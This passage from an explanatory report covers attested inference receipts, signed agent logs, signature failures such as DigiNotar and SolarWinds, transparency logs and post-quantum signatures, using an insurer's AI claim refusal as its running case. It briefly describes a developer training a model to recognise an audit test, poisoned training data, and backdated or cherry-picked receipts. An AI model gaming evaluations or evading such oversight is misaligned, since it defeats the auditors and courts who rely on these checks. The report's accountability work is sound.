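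Privacy and evidence conflict in one respect, because a provider that keeps its zero data retention (ZDR) promise will have deleted the claim file and the refusal long before the court asks for them. The insurer can keep both texts, since it holds the claim file anyway, while the provider signs hashes of the input and output and then deletes its copies. The court can later hash the insurer's copies and compare the results with the signed hashes, and a thief who breaks into the provider's archive will find no claim files.

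## A signed receipt for a single decision

An inference receipt is a signed record that ties one input and one output to a particular model and machine state. A cloud provider that signs the hashes of a claim file and a refusal has already made the core of one. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a common format for these receipts. A program inside a TEE writes and signs one for each request it processes.

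The proposal is one author's working document, not an adopted standard. Tsyrulnikov, of the company Cyntrisec, submitted version 02 to the Internet Engineering Task Force in July 2026, and it expires on 6 January 2027. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), a separate draft from August, lists competing proposals for signed records of agents' actions and of decisions to grant access.

### The fields of a receipt

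Suppose the provider in the insurer's case had issued an AIR receipt on the day of the refusal. With the hashes shortened, its main fields might be:

| Field | Example | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The cloud provider's name | Nothing outside the receipt |
| Receipt number | a90e…, chosen at random | Nothing outside the receipt |
| Time | 12 May, 10:42:07 | Nothing outside the receipt |
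| Model name and version | Claims model, version 3 | Nothing outside the receipt |
| Model hash | 4be1… | The hash in the auditor's statement |
| Input hash | 66d0… | The insurer's copy of the request |
| Output hash | c21f… | The insurer's copy of the response |
| Hash of the hardware report | 8a37… | The report itself |
| Measurements | Three to six values | The report itself |
| Nonce (optional) | 5f02… | Whoever supplied it |
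| Mode | "Production" | Nothing outside the receipt |

A 64-byte signature covers all the fields, and the whole receipt is usually less than a kilobyte. The signature proves only that the program wrote these values, not that they are true. A program can falsely write "production" in the mode field, so Tsyrulnikov lets checkers use that field only to reject receipts marked "evaluation".

For the same reason, Tsyrulnikov calls a receipt evidence and "not an appraisal verdict". The machine under examination produces the receipt, and somebody else has to compare it with the hardware report and a list of acceptable software. The draft requires anyone who checks a receipt to state whether they confirmed only the signature, the format and their own policy rules, or also confirmed that the receipt came from an acceptable TEE. It forbids presenting the weaker result as the stronger one.

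### The court's check

The court's expert needs the receipt, the hardware report with its certificates, a list of approved software, the auditor's statement, and the exact texts the insurer sent and received.

The expert first checks the signature, and version 02 forbids software from reading the fields until this check succeeds. The receipt does not contain the public key, so the expert has to get it elsewhere, and the court has to trust whoever supplies it.

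The expert then finds out whether the key belongs to a genuine machine. The hash of the hardware report must equal the one in the receipt, and the report's certificates must lead to Amazon's root for AWS Nitro or Intel's for TDX. The report must also cover the receipt key. On Nitro, it contains the public key itself. On TDX, the program fills a 64-byte field with a hash that, leaving out some length markers, is

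SHA-512(label ‖ platform ‖ version ‖ connection key ‖ receipt key ‖ nonce ‖ other evidence).

The expert can recompute this only if somebody kept all the inputs. Without this check, a thief who extracted the receipt key could sign a false receipt and attach a genuine report from a different machine. The court now relies on Amazon or Intel, and on whoever guarded the machine against physical attacks.

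The expert next checks the measurements. The program wrote the copies in the receipt, so the expert first matches each one to the hardware report, then compares them with the approved list. A program can also omit some measurements. On TDX, the ones that identify the application are optional, and a receipt without them may show only that some software ran on a standard virtual machine. The expert should reject such a receipt, as well as any report from a machine in debugging mode. For this step, the court must trust whoever drew up the approved list and whoever read the code to confirm that the program correctly hashes the model and the texts it handles.

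The expert can compare the model hash with the auditor's. If the receipt shows 4be1…, the program reported loading the audited version 3. This comparison works only if the auditor and the provider hashed the same files. The draft allows a hash of one weights file, of several files joined together, or of a manifest that can include the tokenizer and configuration. If the auditor hashed only the weights and the provider hashed a manifest, their values would differ even for the same model. The court relies on the approved program to report which files it loaded and on the auditor for the test result.

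In the March version, Tsyrulnikov called the model hash "the cryptographic binding between the receipt and a specific model artifact". The July version is more cautious. The hash identifies the stored files, but the program may compress the weights or change the calculation after loading them, so the model that runs can differ numerically from the one on disk.

Finally, the expert hashes the request and the response that the insurer disclosed. If both hashes match the receipt, these are the texts that the program hashed. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the hash changes whether a forger altered the sum claimed or a document system altered the line breaks. The insurer should therefore store the exact bytes. Even two matches do not prove that the response came from that request. A faulty program could pair one customer's claim with another's refusal, so the court is again relying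 on the approved program.

All these checks can succeed without establishing the date of the refusal. The hardware report usually dates from the program's start, which may be weeks earlier. The time in the receipt comes from the program's clock. On Nitro, that clock follows the host computer's, so an operator who controls the host could backdate a receipt.

Few receipts could pass the full check today. Cyntrisec's demonstration software supports the check only on Nitro. On TDX, its receipts refer to a report made at start-up, while a separate report covers the receipt key, so Tsyrulnikov counts them only as signed logs. The format also does not cover GPUs, and the *Attestable Audits* prototype ran at fewer than two tokens per second on Nitro without a GPU. In late 2026, a court is therefore unlikely to receive a fully checkable AIR receipt for a large language model's decision.

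### What "produced by this model" means

Suppose the receipt passes every check, and the insurer's lawyer tells the court that version 3 produced the refusal. The weights are only one of the things that determined the text. In simplified form,

y = f(W, s, x, d, t, k),

where y is the model's recommendation, W the weights, s the standing instructions (or system prompt), x the claim file, d any documents that the software retrieved, t the results from any tools, and k the sampling settings, including the random numbers that help to choose each word. An employee may then edit the recommendation before the insurer sends its letter.

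| Influence | Whether an AIR receipt covers it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, as a hash of the stored files |
| Standing instructions | If the request contains them or the machine's measurements cover them |
| Retrieved documents | If the request contains them |
| Tool results | If the request contains them |
| Sampling settings | If the request contains them, but the program may not have applied them |
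| An employee's edits | No |

The receipt has a single hash for the whole request, so to prove what the claim file contained, the insurer must also show the court everything else in the request, including any standing instructions. Tsyrulnikov lists separate hashes for these parts, and fields for the sampling settings, as candidates for a future version. The fields would only record the settings the program reported. Nobody could confirm them by running the request again, because calculations on GPUs do not repeat exactly.

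Sampling could mislead the court even if every field in the receipt is accurate. Suppose the model recommends refusal in 30% of runs on this claim file. An insurer that runs the file five times has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one refusal, and it can keep the receipt for that run. The receipt would correctly show that version 3 produced the refusal, but the court would not learn that the model usually recommends payment.

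Changes between the insurer and the model are easier to record. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes that the service sign the link between the client's original request and the response. An intermediary that changes the request or the response also signs a receipt with the hashes from before and after the change. These receipts must form an unbroken chain from the original text to the final one. The signature can also cover the absence of a field, so a gateway that quietly adds that field causes a mismatch.

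The insurer's claims software could sign such a receipt whenever an employee edits a recommendation. The court could then trace the text from the model to the letter, though it would not learn whether the edit was reasonable. Guan notes that AEX does not prove which weights ran or that the provider added no hidden prompt. AEX does not require a TEE, but a program inside one could sign AEX records, combining the two kinds of evidence.

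"Produced" can also have a stronger meaning, that the insurer would have paid if the model had recommended payment. UnitedHealth denies something like this when it describes nH Predict as only a guide. A receipt can't settle the question, which depends on what employees do with the recommendations. Records of how often they overrule the model would be much better evidence. If they had accepted 9,990 of the last 10,000 recommended refusals, the insurer would have trouble arguing that the model was only a guide.

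### Agents that act in many steps

An AI agent might read the claim, look up the policy, ask a repair firm for an estimate and then draft the refusal. AIR provides one receipt per model request and has no field that links the receipts. The court would see several model calls but have no reliable record of what the agent did in between.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine with a GPU in confidential mode. A separate orchestrator handles all the agents' model calls, tool calls and messages. It checks tool calls and messages between agents against a policy and records the agents' activity in a tamper-evident log.

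In tests, Omega took 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 seconds to attest the model and 1.6 seconds to attest the agent. It can store and reuse these results, so each later request needs only about 0.2 seconds to attest the input and output. Along with the answer, the user receives a signed report that covers the model, any adapters, the agent's code, the policies, the input and the output, together with the relevant part of the log. The report covers more than an AIR receipt does. In the paper's example, it also covers the agent's standing instructions, because they are part of the agent's code.

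Bodea and colleagues tested Omega on web tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model. Each agent turn took on average 36% longer than in ordinary containers and 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines, not counting the time for measurements. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds. A policy can require a person's approval for a particular action, so the insurer could have required that approval before the agent sent a refusal, and the log would have recorded the policy decision.

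Bodea and colleagues also used an automated prover to show that, if the hardware reports are sound, a valid report means a genuine Omega machine computed the result. But their prototype left out the hardware privilege levels that would isolate agents from the orchestrator and its log. They estimate that this isolation would add at most 0.03% to the running time, which seems plausible, but their experiments do not test whether it works. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, finds that Omega does not fully solve freshness or tracing work through long chains of delegation.

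Omega's log can show that the agent received an estimate, but not what happened inside the repair firm's system. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes having the services that an agent calls sign the records instead. In this protocol, called Sello, a request works as follows:

1. The agent presents an access token, which contains its owner's public key and carries the signature of whoever issued it.
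2. The repair firm's service handles the request and writes a receipt with the hashes of the request and the answer, the outcome and the time.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a transparency log.
4. The owner searches the log for the hash of the token, checks each receipt and decrypts it.

The agent and the company running it have none of the services' keys, so they cannot forge these receipts. Each receipt is 467 bytes. On a laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to send it to a real log.

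In this case the owner is the insurer, so the policyholder could not read the receipts. But the hash of the token is still readable in the log, so a court that knows the token could count the entries and order the insurer to decrypt them all.

Sello records nothing if the agent does not call a participating service, and a service could collude with the agent's operator to sign a false receipt. Figuera also acknowledges that no service has adopted Sello, because services have little reason to.

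Other designs place the signer elsewhere or add different checks. In *Tracekit Box* (2026), a signer outside the agent's sandbox approves and signs whatever leaves it, but commands that stay inside go unrecorded. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) ties an agent's certificate to its model and list of tools, so an agent that acquires a new tool loses its access until somebody authorises it again. Zhou also proves that one unverifiable agent in the middle of a chain prevents end-to-end verification of everything after it. Zhou's basic checks take 97 microseconds, and *Proof of Execution* (2026), another system for signed action records, adds about 2.7 milliseconds per execution. These delays are small for an agent whose every model call takes a second or more, so speed is less of a problem than getting parties with no stake in the outcome to sign.

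### Receipts that the insurer leaves out

The insurer that ran the claim file five times could hand over one valid receipt and not disclose the other four. Sequence numbers help a little, because a court that receives numbers 117 and 119 can ask for 118. In March, Tsyrulnikov advised checkers to look for such gaps as a sign of missed receipts, but the July version describes the numbers as informational only. The numbers start again whenever the program restarts, a compromised program can write any number, and receipts missing from the end leave no gap.

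A hash chain is stronger. As in a TEE's measurement register, each value depends on everything recorded before it, so if somebody removes a record from the middle, the later values no longer match. But whoever keeps the chain can still cut off the end, or rebuild the whole chain if they also control the signing key, so they need to deposit the latest value regularly with someone else. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) compares several options by whom the relying party has to trust, such as the operator of a transparency log or a timestamping service. The paper's own system uses a blockchain and depends on it to keep running. Its full records take 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log.

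A transparency log cannot reveal a receipt that nobody submitted, so the court's trust domain would have to require submission. The log's operator can also omit matching receipts from search results. Figuera suggests three remedies. The operator can sign a statement that the results are complete, the owner can download and search the whole log, or services can submit each receipt to several independent logs.

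The insurer could also print the receipt's hash on the refusal letter. This would commit it to one receipt before anyone sued, but it could still have picked the run it preferred. The court needs every receipt for that claim to find the other four runs.

If the provider publishes the root of a Merkle tree over each day's receipts, the insurer can show that a receipt is among them without disclosing other customers' receipts. Showing that no other receipt exists for the same claim is much harder, as it is with training documents.

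### When the model ran

In a replay, somebody presents an old receipt as if it were new. For example, a provider could save computing time by returning a stored answer with its genuine receipt. Sending a fresh nonce with each claim file prevents this, as it does for hardware reports. The insurer's software can also keep a list of receipt numbers and reject any repeats.

The court faces the opposite risk, that the insurer presents a new receipt as an old one. After the policyholder sues, the insurer might run the claim file through the audited version 3 and say that the receipt dates from the refusal. A nonce from the insurer would not help, because a nonce proves freshness only to the party that issued it, as Tsyrulnikov points out.

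The policyholder's software could instead submit a nonce, a random number used only once, with the claim. If the receipt contains the nonce, the program must have signed the receipt after the nonce was chosen. If an independent log also recorded the receipt on the day of the refusal, the program must have signed it by then. Together, the nonce and the log entry limit when the signing could have happened without relying on the program's clock.

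### Guessable texts and stored receipts

A hash hides a text only if nobody can guess it. If the model's response is always either "refuse" or "approve", anyone who obtains the receipt can hash both words and see which matches. The same method works for a request that contains only a nine-digit policy number, because a computer can try all one billion possibilities within minutes.

The usual remedy is a salt, a secret random value that the program adds before hashing:

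output hash = H(salt ‖ output).

An outsider would then have to guess the salt too, which is infeasible if the salt is long enough. But the court also needs the salt to check the insurer's documents, and an insurer that wanted to avoid the check could claim to have lost it, so the provider or the policyholder should keep a copy. Tsyrulnikov suggests that the nonce could serve as the salt, but if the receipt also lists the nonce, anyone who has the receipt has the salt, so a separate random value is safer.

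Receipts can reveal how many claims the insurer handles and when, even if nobody can guess the texts. The same key signs every receipt from one running program, so an observer can link the receipts and look at their times. Frequent key changes make this harder, but each new key needs its own hardware report.

Companies also have to store receipts for a long time if courts are to use them, and an append-only log never deletes anything. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes such a log for agents' actions, acknowledges that this conflicts with the right to erasure under data protection law. Companies can reduce the conflict by publishing only salted hashes and keeping the texts and salts elsewhere. If every copy of a text and its salt is gone, the hash in the log reveals practically nothing about the claim. It also no longer proves anything about the claim, so the insurer should keep the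 text and salt until the deadline for a lawsuit has passed.

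## False, outdated and stolen signatures

An insurer that keeps a receipt for years may find that its signature still verifies when a court asks for it. Even so, a statement can mislead a relying party in at least six ways while every check of its signature succeeds:

| What went wrong | Example in the insurer's case | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The signer lied | The auditor never ran the 500 test claims | The records of the test runs |
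| Somebody deceived the signer | The developer trained the model to recognise the test | A comparison with the model's decisions on real claims |
| Somebody coerced the signer | A government ordered the cloud provider to confirm that version 3 ran | Evidence from a signer outside that government's reach |
| The statement is narrower than readers assume | The auditor tested water-damage claims, but the insurer also uses the model for fire claims | A careful reading of the statement |
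| The statement is out of date | In April, researchers found a flaw that the audit in March had missed | A current list of withdrawn statements |
| Somebody stole the key | A thief signed an audit statement for version 4 in the auditor's name | The auditor's own register of what it signed |

The court should respond differently depending on whether the signer lied, was deceived or was coerced. If an auditor lied, its other certificates are doubtful too, but if one developer deceived it, its work for other developers may be sound. Coercion is especially hard to detect because a coerced signature looks the same as a voluntary one, and a secrecy order may forbid the signer to mention it.

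A narrow statement misleads people partly because they trust the signer on things it never vouched for. Allen and colleagues note that how trustworthy a source is often indicates how trustworthy its data is. This is reasonable for a weather report, but a cloud provider that is reliable about hashes may know nothing about water damage. People can make a similar mistake with outdated statements by assuming they still hold. The Coalition for Secure AI treats a signed property as true at the time of signing, so readers have to check elsewhere whether it is still true.

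Companies have relied on signatures for websites and software for decades, and some of their failures are well documented.

| Case | First known misuse | Discovery that exposed it | Time to discovery | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | 10 July 2011 | Late August 2011, by a Gmail user in Iran | Seven weeks | At least 531 false certificates |
| SolarWinds | Late March 2020 | December 2020, by a customer | More than eight months | About 18,000 customers received the harmful software |
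| Microsoft | 15 May 2023 | 15 June 2023, by a customer | One month | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts |

### DigiNotar's false certificates

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose root keys were accepted by browsers around the world. An intruder entered its network in June 2011 and soon used it to issue certificates for other people's websites, including Google's. DigiNotar found some of these certificates on 19 July and revoked them, but did not warn the public. A Gmail user in Iran saw a warning only because Google's browser, Chrome, had its own list of the keys that Google's sites used. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that the false Google certificate had reached about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran.

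DigiNotar's records were incomplete, so nobody could list all the false certificates and revoke them one by one. Browser makers instead removed its root keys, which also made its genuine certificates useless. The Dutch government, which used DigiNotar certificates for its own websites, took over the company's operations in early September. DigiNotar went bankrupt later that month.

An AI auditor should keep its register of signed certificates on a different system from the one that signs them. If an intruder uses its signing key, the auditor can then identify the genuine certificates, and a court doesn't have to reject them all. Relying parties also need an alternative auditor. An insurer whose models all depend on one auditor might keep accepting its certificates after a break-in because the insurer can't operate without them.

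### Harmful updates from SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells network management software. Intruders got into the system that built its Orion product and added a backdoor before SolarWinds signed the finished update. Customers then downloaded the update from the company's own website. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among those whose systems the intruders went on to exploit. The security company FireEye, itself a customer, found the backdoor while investigating a theft of its own tools.

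The intruders in the SolarWinds attack didn't need the company's signing key, because SolarWinds itself signed their code, so protecting the key better would not have helped. The Coalition for Secure AI nevertheless cites the attack as an example of the danger of leaked signing keys.

An AI developer could make the same mistake if someone poisoned its training data or replaced a file before signing. The developer would sign the result in good faith, and every customer's signature check would succeed. Makers of ordinary software can reduce this risk by having a second team build the program on separate machines and compare the hashes. Developers of large models mostly can't, because repeating the training produces different weights, so they have to rely more on training records and tests of the finished model.

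### The stolen Microsoft key

In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a Microsoft key from 2016 to sign its own access tokens, which are statements that a user has logged in. It then used the tokens to read other people's email. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government investigation, links the group to China and reports that it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

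The State Department discovered the intrusion through a detailed access log that Microsoft sold only as a premium service. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or compromised devices and did not discover until 26 June that someone else was signing with its key.

Microsoft had intended to retire that key in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after the work contributed to a major outage, and it had no alarm for keys that were too old. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the software that checked tokens let it work for business and government accounts too. In a trust domain, this flaw is a failure to enforce the rule on who may sign which kind of statement.

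The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. It recommended that cloud providers replace keys automatically, store them in isolated systems and limit what each key can sign, in some cases to a single customer. It also recommended checking tokens against a record of those issued. Google's system, for example, gives each credential a unique identifier and records it, so a forged credential has no matching entry. A cloud provider that signs inference receipts could also record each receipt this way and let courts query the record.

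Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft but had confirmed none when the Board finished its review in March 2024. In September 2023 it had published a probable explanation, but it soon realised that the evidence did not support it. It corrected the explanation only six months later, after repeated questions from the Board. A court that relies on a cloud provider's signatures would need to learn of such doubts much sooner, because it must know when the thief got the key to tell which signatures to reject.

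### Short validity

If a key expires quickly, a thief has less time to use it. Someone who steals a key at a random moment in its life has, on average, half of that life left, or 45 days for a 90-day key. A thief who took Microsoft's key in 2021 could not have used it in 2023 if Microsoft had been replacing it every 90 days and the checking software had rejected the old keys.

Sigstore's certificates for signing models last only minutes, but a signed statement can stay valid for much longer. An auditor might use a key for ten minutes to sign a result that stays valid for a year, provided there is reliable evidence that the signing took place within those ten minutes.

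Without that evidence, a stolen key can be used to forge old statements even after it expires. A thief who has the auditor's key from May can sign a new statement in December and date it 12 May. A customer checking a live service would reject the expired key, but a court checking a record from May would expect that key.

Short validity also does not protect against a signer who lies or has been deceived. SolarWinds would have signed the harmful update even with a new key. Renewing keys more often also adds routine work, and Microsoft's outage shows why companies are tempted to stop doing it. A provider whose renewal system fails may have to choose between halting its service and accepting expired keys.

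### Revocation and why checkers miss it

An issuer can revoke a key or a statement before it expires. It usually publishes a signed list of withdrawn items, or runs a server that answers questions about one item at a time. The relying party's software has to obtain this information, and there are several common reasons why it does not:

- The server is unavailable, and the software accepts the certificate anyway so that an outage does not stop all work.
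- An attacker who controls the network blocks the request, which looks the same as an outage.
- The software is using a stored copy of the list from before the withdrawal.
- The software checks whether the issuer has withdrawn the key, but not whether it has withdrawn the particular statement.

The ability to withdraw individual signed statements is likely to matter for AI audits. An auditor that discovers an error in its test claims should withdraw the audit result, but a program that checks only certificates would continue to accept it because nothing is wrong with the auditor's key.

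A relying party can refuse any certificate whose status it cannot confirm, but a busy insurer may not accept the interruptions. One compromise is for the signer to attach a recent signed statement that the certificate is still valid. The relying party's software can then reject any certificate that arrives without this statement, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking requests to the issuer.

After a key is stolen, the court also has to decide which older signatures to accept. Suppose a thief copied the auditor's key on 1 June and the auditor revoked it on 1 September. The court can keep accepting statements if independent evidence shows they were signed before 1 June. It should accept later ones only if they match a register that the thief could not alter. If nobody knows the date of the theft, as in Microsoft's case, there is no safe cut-off date, and the court has to check every statement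 the key ever signed against the register.

Revocation works only after somebody has discovered the problem. In the three cases above, that took between one month and more than eight.

### Splitting a key among several holders

A signer can make theft harder by dividing its private key into shares, so that a certain number of holders must cooperate to sign. One method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Let the private key be x, choose a random number a, and calculate

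f(z) = x + a × z.

With x = 7 and a = 3, three holders receive f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 and f(3) = 16. Any two can work out the line and find its value at z = 0, which is 7. Real systems use numbers of about 77 digits and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key. In threshold signing, each holder uses its share to produce part of a signature, and software combines the parts, without reconstructing the key, into a signature that verifies with the ordinary public key.

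Suppose a thief has a 2% chance of stealing any given share in a year, and the thefts are independent. The chance of getting at least two of the three is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%,

compared with 2% for an undivided key. The holders can also replace their shares regularly without changing the public key, so a thief who steals one share this year cannot combine it with another next year. On the other hand, if two holders lose their shares, nobody can sign.

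Splitting a key among holders in different countries also helps against coercion, because a government that can compel the holder in its own country still needs a share from abroad. Two independent auditors each examine the model and answer for their own result, whereas key holders might only approve a hash that the same computer shows them all. If SolarWinds had split its key among ten employees who all relied on the system that built the software, they would probably still have signed the harmful update.

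### The hash tree behind a transparency log

A transparency log makes it hard to use a stolen key in secret if relying parties reject statements missing from the log. After DigiNotar, Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, which provides such logs for website certificates. Chrome has required it for new public certificates since 2018.

The log uses a Merkle tree, the same structure with which a developer can prove that a document belongs to its training data. For each entry, the log's operator calculates

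leaf = H(0 ‖ entry),

and then combines the results in pairs:

node = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right).

The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. The operator keeps hashing pairs up to the root, then signs the root, the number of entries and the time together.

Suppose the log has eight entries, A to H, and the court wants to check that the auditor's statement is entry C. The court's software computes the leaf for C from its own copy of the statement. The operator sends three more hashes: the leaf for D, the node for A and B, and the node for E to H. The software then calculates

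1. CD = H(1 ‖ C ‖ D)
2. ABCD = H(1 ‖ AB ‖ CD)
3. root = H(1 ‖ ABCD ‖ EFGH)

If the result equals the signed root, the statement is in the log. To make a different statement pass as entry C under the same root, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to this inclusion proof. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, the proof for a log with a billion entries has about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. The court can check the proof without downloading the log.

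The operator also has to show that it has not removed or altered any entries. A checker that kept yesterday's root can request a consistency proof, a similar short list of hashes from which it can calculate both that root and today's. If the results match the two roots, today's log begins with all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

An operator could still maintain two logs that both pass these checks, and show the court one that contains a forged statement and the auditor one that doesn't. To detect this, the court and the auditor have to compare roots or rely on witnesses. A witness is an independent organisation that signs each new root after checking that it is consistent with the last one it saw. If the court requires signatures from a majority of the known witnesses, the operator needs dishonest witnesses to maintain both logs.

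### Who has to watch the log

A log operator accepts entries without knowing whether they are true. If a thief uses a stolen key to sign a false audit statement for version 4 and submits it, the log will contain permanent proof that the statement exists. Detecting that the statement is false usually requires someone with information the operator lacks.

| Who watches | What they look for |
|---|---|
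| The auditor | Statements in its name that it never signed |
| The developer | Statements about its models that it doesn't recognise, such as an audit it never ordered |
| The accreditation body | Audits outside the auditor's approved field, or more audits than its staff could have done |
| The insurer | Withdrawals that affect a model it uses |

Google could have found the false DigiNotar certificate this way within a day or so of its being logged, because it knew which certificates it had ordered. SolarWinds would have gained little, because it would have seen its own genuine signature on its own release. Watchers can also learn little from a log that stores only hashes, so audit statements should show the signer and the model's hash in readable form.

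Even if an auditor checks every hour, the insurer could act on a false statement between checks. The insurer could wait a few days before using a newly certified model, giving others time to object. That delay matters little for a model that will stay in service for months. Waiting is less practical for inference receipts, because the insurer may want to act within seconds, and a provider may produce millions of receipts a day that nobody else can check.

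A log is most useful against someone who wants to hide a statement from the people it concerns, and least useful against an auditor who is willing to lie in public. Even then, it preserves the evidence. If a court asks about the statement eighteen months later, the auditor cannot deny having signed it or replace it with a more careful version.

### When the cryptography itself weakens

Someone may discover how to forge a key's signatures without stealing the key. On 2 December 2026 the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other government bodies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The three bodies did not consider the discoveries an immediate and widespread threat.

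Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. These standards use different mathematics and are meant to resist future quantum computers. Both companies now intend to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

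The large cloud providers support a faster change to post-quantum cryptography. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle are among the eight companies behind Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January. An executive order earlier in 2026 had already moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030.

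The announcement names no algorithms, so a court cannot tell whether it applies to the signature on a particular receipt. Most signatures on software and hardware reports still use older methods, which a large quantum computer could break in any case.

Companies have generally upgraded encryption before signatures. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that protection against future decryption is more urgent, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted data now and read it years later. A signature forged in 2035 cannot deceive someone who did their checking in 2026.

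This reasoning fails for attestations that must serve as evidence for years. If somebody can forge the old signatures by 2035, they can create a receipt dated 12 May 2026. A court could not tell it from a genuine one by the signature alone. The insurer could also disown a genuine receipt by arguing that anyone might have made it.

### Dated timestamps and new signatures

A timestamp can preserve the value of an old signature if somebody obtains it before forgery becomes feasible. The holder of the receipt sends a hash to a timestamping service, which adds the date and signs both with a newer method:

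t = Sign(H(m ‖ s ‖ c) ‖ date).

Here m is the original statement, s is its old signature, and c is the set of certificates and revocation lists a checker will need. The timestamping service does not see the statement or vouch for its truth. In 2035, the court checks the timestamp t with the newer method and learns that m and s already existed in, say, January 2027. If forging s was still infeasible then, the court can rely on s. If the newer method later starts to weaken, someone must get another timestamp over the whole package before the method fails.

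The original signer can also sign the statement again with a new key. This works well for an auditor who still has the records and stands by the result. But an auditor may go out of business, and a chip cannot sign a new report about what it ran in the past, because each report describes the machine's state at the time of signing. Old hardware reports and inference receipts therefore need timestamps. Anyone who holds a copy can request one.

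The cost is low because one timestamp can cover many records. An insurer with a million receipts can arrange them in a hash tree and timestamp only the root. Each receipt then needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, to prove it was in the batch. The insurer should timestamp the receipts soon, since outsiders don't know which methods are weak or how quickly others might find the same weaknesses.

A timestamp from 2027 cannot reveal that a signature was forged in 2026. Since the weaknesses have always existed, somebody else could have found them earlier and kept quiet. There is no public evidence that anyone did, and a court probably shouldn't reject an ordinary insurance receipt because of that possibility alone, especially if the provider's records agree with it.

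The new signatures also call for some caution. NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic released separate results on a quantum attack against problems of this type. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by outside cryptographers, finds that the attack requires far too much computation to threaten ML-DSA. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest version. But the cryptographers expect improvements to the attack and do not know whether these will reduce the computation needed against the standards themselves.

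*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic researchers had used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a newer proposed signature scheme also designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods and encourages combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. An auditor could sign each certificate with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, whose security depends only on hash functions. A forger would have to break both schemes if the court requires both signatures to verify, but only the weaker one if the court accepts either.

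These signatures are much larger than the 64-byte one in an AIR receipt. ML-DSA signatures take between 2,420 and 4,627 bytes, depending on the security level, and SLH-DSA signatures take at least 7,856. The extra size is trivial for a yearly audit certificate, but adding both signatures to a receipt of less than a kilobyte would make it more than ten times as large. A provider could instead sign the root of a hash tree over each minute's receipts, though each receipt would then have to wait a short time for its signature.

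Hardware will probably be the slowest part to change. Otto reports that the NSA has told organisations to list the public-key algorithms they use and identify equipment they cannot update. If a chip can sign reports with only one method, its owner may have to replace the chip when that method fails. An insurer or cloud provider buying servers now should ask whether the maker can change the signature method through an update, because courts may still be examining those servers' reports in the 2030s.

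## Cryptographic proofs and re-checking where no signer is trusted by all

A court may not trust any signer to attest which model ran. The cloud provider might own part of the developer, and someone might have extracted the chip's key. A zero-knowledge proof of inference can settle part of the question without a signer by proving that an output follows from a given input and a committed set of weights.

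### How a proof of inference works

In the insurer's case, the provider and the court's expert would take these steps:

1. The provider publishes C, a short commitment that fixes the weights W.
2. The model reads the claim file x and produces the recommendation y = f(W, x).
3. The provider repeats the calculation, records the intermediate results, and uses them to compute a proof that it knows weights which match C and which turn x into y.
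4. The expert runs a checking program on C, x, y and the proof, and gets yes or no.

The expert needs neither the weights nor a GPU. It may seem odd that an ordinary processor can check a calculation that it would struggle to perform, but matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, shows how this is possible. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = D. The expert picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether

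A × (B × r) = D × r.

For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, multiplying A by B the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while this test takes three million. If even one entry in D is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, as long as r comes from a large enough range and the provider fixed D before learning r.

When a proof is made for anyone to check later, nobody is present to pick r, so the provider's program derives r by hashing everything the provider has committed to so far. Any change to D therefore also changes r. Real systems are more complicated because they must also hide the weights and prove steps such as rounding.

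### FlashProve on a 400-billion-parameter model

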